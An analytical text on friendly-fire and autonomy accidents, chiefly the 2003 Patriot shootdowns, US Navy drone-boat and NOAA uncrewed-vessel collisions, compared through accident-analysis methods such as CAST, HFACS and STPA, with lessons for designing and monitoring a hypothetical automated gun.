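The main official account of the first shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado began its descent to an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Patriot's software matched the flight path to its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew saw a symbol for one coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) request and received no reply. The crew followed their rules of engagement and fired, and both airmen died.

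The inquiry found eight contributory factors. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a kind of power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, so it relied on the encrypted Mode 4. The approach procedure did not account for where the Patriot batteries were, and the instructions for flying without IFF were misleading.

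The battery was also operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from its headquarters, not that the machine acted alone. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the wider air picture that might have let them identify the Tornado.

The crew had about a minute to decide. According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training did not focus on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed its flight path and no longer been classified as a missile. FlightGlobal, citing a US Central Command report, says the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had less than a minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of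 MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 s. The British inquiry's figure of about a minute is safer to use because the inquiry had the crew's statements, and Hawley may be counting a shorter part of the sequence.

Two more incidents followed. A Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and destroyed it with a missile, causing no casualties. About a week later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that neighbouring Patriot radars following the same aircraft could create false missile tracks.

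### A rare error among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy missiles during the 30 days of combat, a ratio it gave as 4,000 to 1. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but the board judged it a poor match for airspace with so many friendly aircraft.

Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Ding gives 25% because he also counts the F-16 incident. But the system shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,500 flights. That looks better than the limit of one in 10,000 approaches claimed for the fictional gun, although many of the flights may never have come near a battery. The same record can look excellent or unacceptable depending on the denominator, so a safety case should give both figures.

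The panel recommended fixing Mode 4, creating safe return corridors for aircraft, connecting air defence systems better, and giving operators more control. The British recommended an IFF check by radio challenge after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) recommended operating manually and keeping batteries in contact with headquarters.

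Much of this was already known to the people involved. The Army briefing noted that too few friendly aircraft had been identified in past exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that Mode 4's poor performance had never been permanently fixed. Hawley, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, found that operational tests had also revealed the misclassification problem, but developers did not fully correct it and operators did not learn about it in training. Testers had often labeled human performance problems as "training" issues to be fixed later, and most were never fixed.

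Reform was also slow. In a later test of new Patriot software, Hawley's team saw many of the same problems, including engagements of friendly aircraft. In September 2016 the Army was only starting the operational test of a Patriot version meant to improve identification and reduce false tracks, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office.

### CAST: explaining one accident in depth

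Causal Analysis based on STAMP (CAST) applies Leveson's theory of accidents as failures of control to an event that has already happened. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, used it on the Tornado case. His version has nine steps:

1. Identify the system and the hazards.
2. State the constraints that should have prevented them.
3. Draw the control structure, with each controller's duties, commands and feedback.
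4. Set out the events that led to the loss.
5. Examine the equipment and the people closest to it, including failures and unsafe interactions.
6. Move up the structure level by level, and explain why each level allowed the poor control below it.
7. Examine communication and coordination across the whole structure.
8. Look for changes over time that increased the risk.
9. Make recommendations.

Most of the work is in step 6. For each decision, analysts record what the person knew, what they did not know, and what they believed. McCarthy's findings include these:

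| Level | Weakness in control | Belief behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot battery | No Mode 1 codes and no data link | Mode 4 would be enough to identify friends |
| Tornado crew | No sign that their IFF had failed | IFF was working |
| Patriot battalion | Let the battery work cut off, and did not pass on narrower missile criteria by radio | Possibly that IFF would still identify friends |
| British air wing | Checked only Mode 4 before take-off | The cockpit would display any later fault |
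| Air operations command | Set approach speeds and heights without regard to Patriot positions | Not established |

The RAF inquiry had already found most of these weaknesses. McCarthy adds useful questions about who allowed the battery to operate in that state, and he recommends checking an aircraft's IFF whenever it passes to a new controller. He also notes that a ground crew cannot discover it has loaded the wrong IFF codes by checking with those same codes.

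However, he worked from published summaries, and he marks several of his explanations as guesses. Leveson, who developed CAST, supervised the thesis, so it is not an independent evaluation of the method. Testing whether CAST reveals more than an ordinary inquiry would require two teams, one using each method, to investigate the same accident separately with the same evidence.

### HFACS: comparing many accidents

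The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts the human causes of accidents into standard categories. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for US naval aviation and published it in 2000, building on the psychologist James Reason's idea that accidents pass through holes in several layers of defence. Analysts work upwards through four levels, which for the Tornado might look like this:

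- *Unsafe acts* are errors and violations. The crew's decision to fire was an error, since they broke no rule.
- *Preconditions* include fatigue, poor teamwork and the technical surroundings. Here they were the false label, the missing air picture and the short time.
- *Unsafe supervision* includes poor planning and failure to correct a known problem. The battalion let the battery operate without Mode 1 codes.
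- *Organisational influences* include resources, procedures and culture. The Army trained crews to trust the system.

Fixed categories let a safety office count how often each type of cause appears across events. If 30 of 50 near misses at different bases involve a known problem that supervisors did not correct, another warning on the operator's screen is probably the wrong remedy. CAST produces a separate explanation for each event, which makes causes harder to compare and count across events.

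Designers cannot tell from an HFACS category what to change, though. HFACS also starts from a human act, so a flawed classifier tends to appear only as part of the operator's surroundings, and there is no obvious category for the contractor who chose the training data. For the gun, it makes sense to use HFACS to sort all near misses and CAST to study the most serious ones.

### What the gun has to record

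Both methods depend on records that exist before the accident. For each engagement, the gun should store:

- the radar and camera data, and the classifier's label, confidence and software version;
- what the operator's screen displayed at each moment;
- every command, with the time at which the sender sent it and the receiver got it;
- each change of mode, and who or what caused it;
- every command that the run-time monitor blocked.

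Investigators need the clocks on the console and the gun to agree. In the original helicopter case, the veto came 3 s after the firing sequence started. If the two clocks can differ by 4 s, investigators cannot tell whether the operator was late or the gun failed to act on a valid veto, and these findings require opposite remedies.

HFACS also requires duty rosters, training records and orders from supervisors. CAST requires earlier records too, covering design decisions, rejected changes and the reasons for accepting each risk. A recorder on the gun cannot supply any of these, so the programme has to keep them.

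Such records are often missing. The Defense Science Board noted that the data were often insufficient to establish exactly what had caused the Patriot incidents. The Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* says British investigators had trouble getting American technical data in a format their systems could read. Data can also be missing after road accidents. Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no federal requirement for partly automated cars to record data during a crash.

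In the gun's FMEA, the engagement recorder ranked low once the team gave most weight to severity, because its failure kills nobody. That ranking is right for a single engagement. But if the recorder's disk is full when an accident happens, investigators could miss the cause, and the same fault could then lead to another accident. This is a good reason to fit the warning light despite the low ranking.

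### Which method could have found the Patriot's problems

Each factor in the shootdowns belongs to a type that some method in the earlier sections looks for:

| Factor | Method | What it could have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Very broad missile criteria | Count of expected traffic | With 4,000 friendly flights per missile, even rare errors matter |
| IFF failure with no cockpit warning | FMEA | A hidden failure, which analysts must combine with a second one |
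| Mode 4 silent and no Mode 1 codes | Fault tree | Nothing identifies the aircraft if both modes are unavailable |
| Battery cut off from headquarters | STPA control structure | No feedback brings the crew the wider air picture |
| One minute to decide | Paired decision-loop diagram | Whether a better label could arrive before the deadline |
| Training to trust the system | SHERPA; trials with false labels | Crews may accept a label without checking it (automation bias) |
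| Approach procedure that ignored the batteries | STPA for several controllers | One command plans the descent, another controls the missiles |
| False tracks from neighbouring radars | Trials with several radars | An error that one radar alone does not produce |

The fault tree needs particular care where failures could share a cause. If a single power supply fed both IFF modes in the Tornado, loading the Mode 1 codes would not have saved the aircraft, and a tree that treated the two modes as independent would have made the system look safer than it was.

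The table is much easier to write now than it would have been in 2002. Somebody who knows how the aircraft was lost can go straight to the right row, but a team at the time would have seen that row among hundreds of others. STPA was not available when the Army introduced Patriot in the early 1980s. A tired or hurried team might still have missed a problem that its method could have found.

It is fairer to ask what people knew before the accidents. Exercises and tests had already exposed the weak identification and the misclassification, so a better method of finding failures would have added little for those factors. The Army needed somebody with the authority and money to fix them. The missing cockpit warning seems to have come to light only in the investigation, so an FMEA of the aircraft might well have helped. Ding considers the false tracks that led to the loss of the F/A-18 relatively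 unpredictable.

Hindsight also distorts judgements about the crew. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the people at the radar. FlightGlobal reports that the same unit had successfully engaged a ballistic missile the day before. A rule about when to wait has to work for both friendly aircraft and real missiles.

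### The drone boats off California

Less is certain about two accidents in US Navy trials in 2025. According to an August 2025 Reuters report, carried by TRT World, an uncrewed boat stalled during a test off California in July. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another uncrewed boat hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Two companies, Saronic and BlackSea, had built the boats. Reuters obtained videos of the crash and checked them against images of the coast and the boat type, so the collision is well established.

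In a separate test some weeks earlier, a support boat was towing a BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, and rescuers pulled him out. This account comes from four unnamed people, and Reuters notes that another outlet reported the accident first.

There is much less evidence about what caused the accidents. One unnamed person with direct knowledge blamed both on a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Two unnamed people said the Pentagon had paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of that external software. L3Harris defended the safety of its product. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment on the accidents, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about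 their cause. Without official findings, the pause is weak evidence that L3Harris's software caused the accidents.

Analysts can still use the reports to raise questions, such as whether external software could command a boat to accelerate while another boat is towing it, and whether a stalled boat signals to the others that it has stopped. In STPA, "provide thrust while under tow" would be an unsafe control action, and the corresponding constraint is simple enough to test in harbour. But a team should not base an occurrence score on one anonymous explanation.

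### Lake Erie: monitoring that matches the autonomy

On 10 August 2024 a motor yacht hit a small uncrewed research vessel on Lake Erie. The research vessel's owner, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), had described it as "remotely-piloted, semi-autonomous", according to WTOL's *NOAA claims ownership of watercraft found in Monroe County harbor*. At the time of the collision it was in a hold mode, in which it steered itself back to its position if it drifted more than 150 feet away.

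The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* reports that the pilot of an uncrewed research vessel was monitoring it from home, with its navigation cameras and video recording switched off. A yacht approached at about 20 knots. Only about a foot of the research vessel's hull stood above the water, and the waves were three feet high. The collision destroyed the research vessel, damaged the yacht and slightly injured the yacht's operator.

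The NTSB issued six recommendations on 27 October 2026. In the one most relevant to military systems, it asked NOAA to match its monitoring to the vessel's actual level of autonomy, taking account of its location and operating mode. Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* adds that the board found passive monitoring insufficient in waters that recreational boats often use. The board also found no industry-wide standards for the visibility of uncrewed vessels or for how they avoid collisions, and it asked the US Coast Guard to develop some.

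Although the machine was remotely piloted, it steered itself in hold mode, and with the cameras off nobody kept a proper lookout. A mode that reduces the pilot's work can increase the need for supervision, because the pilot has fewer reasons to pay attention. The gun's hold mode has the same weakness if the operator treats it as a break.

Better monitoring might not have prevented the collision. At 20 knots a boat covers 500 m in about 49 s, and a pilot who saw it coming would still have needed a way to move the vessel or warn the yacht. The board's call for a more visible design addresses that part of the problem. Ordering the gun's operator to watch more closely would be a similar mistake, because at 100 m/s only 2 s are available.

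### Accidents that begin in acquisition

Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* that many military accidents have causes that date back years, to when officials and contractors specified and built the software. Under the "waterfall" model common in US defence programmes, a team fixes the requirements first and then designs, builds and tests in sequence. Operators mostly see the system near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding thinks this leads to accidents in three ways: screens confuse operators, developers miss hazards that operators would have noticed, and known faults remain because it is too late to correct them.

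Developers can underestimate a hazard when they misjudge how crews will use a system. A timing error built up in the software of the Patriot air defense system when it ran for long periods, and in 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

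Ding tests the argument on four cases:

- In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Its Aegis combat system had correct data showing the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported it descending. The display gave no rate of change in altitude, although an engineer with combat experience had pressed for one during development.
- The Patriot's contractor left operator feedback until late in development, so crews had to cope with weak identification in service.
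- In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker, and ten sailors died. Crew members had lost track of which station controlled the propellers. The Navy had not consulted its own human factors experts when it modernised the touch-screen controls.
- In the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, Air Force planning software began to fail under the number of flights. Its developers, who worked closely with users, made several corrections within 12 hours.

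Something like the gun's dropped veto may have actually happened in the Vincennes case, too. According to one reconstruction, Aegis gave the airliner a new track number, and the old number went to a US Navy aircraft that was landing. A crew member who asked about the old number would have received the Navy aircraft's data.

Ding gives good evidence that these weaknesses existed. For Aegis, he cites government auditors who did their interviews before the shootdown, which reduces hindsight bias. His evidence that the waterfall model caused the accidents is weaker. Most US military software of the period came from similar processes, and other Aegis ships did not shoot down airliners. As Ding acknowledges, the only success in the sample is a planning tool used on a single 17-day mission.

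Frequent updates also require more testing than the argument accounts for. If each new version of the gun's software needs 3,000 trials, a team that releases one every month will never finish testing. Most of the benefit of involving operators probably comes from their early influence on prototypes and requirements, which does not require constant changes to the version in service.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

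Ding sets his argument against two older theories. Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984, concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling requires central control and fixed procedures, because trouble spreads before anyone can discuss it, while complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise. An organisation cannot fully do both, so some accidents are unavoidable.

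Scharre applies this view to autonomous weapons. The damage a weapon can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long a person takes to correct it once it starts to fail. Testing and training reduce the risk but cannot remove it, so he prefers to keep a person in the loop as a fail-safe. The Tornado case shows the limits of that remedy, since the crew that launched the missile had about a minute to decide against it.

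High-reliability theory is more optimistic. It comes from studies of organisations with good safety records, such as the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. These organisations defer to experienced people, study small failures, and move authority up or down as needed. But many of the operations studied took place outside combat, where safety competed with fewer other goals. A carrier crew can also practise landings far more often than a Patriot crew can practise against a real missile.

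Each theory explains a different part of the Patriot record. The false tracks behind the F/A-18 shootdown look like a normal accident, because the radars interacted in a way that few people would have expected. High-reliability theorists would criticise the inexperienced crews and rote drills. Ding's account best explains why developers left a known misclassification in the software, and it is the most useful of the three to a design team because it points to decisions that the team can still change. Normal accident theory is the hardest to test, because another accident seems to confirm it but a long safe period does not refute it.

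For the gun, normal accident theory supports adding slack, such as a minimum time on the screen before firing. High-reliability theory supports using experienced operators who can report near misses without fear of punishment. Ding's argument supports involving operators when engineers specify the hold command, and reserving contract money for changes after the first trials. An operator who had used a similar console might have asked then what happens when a hold expires.
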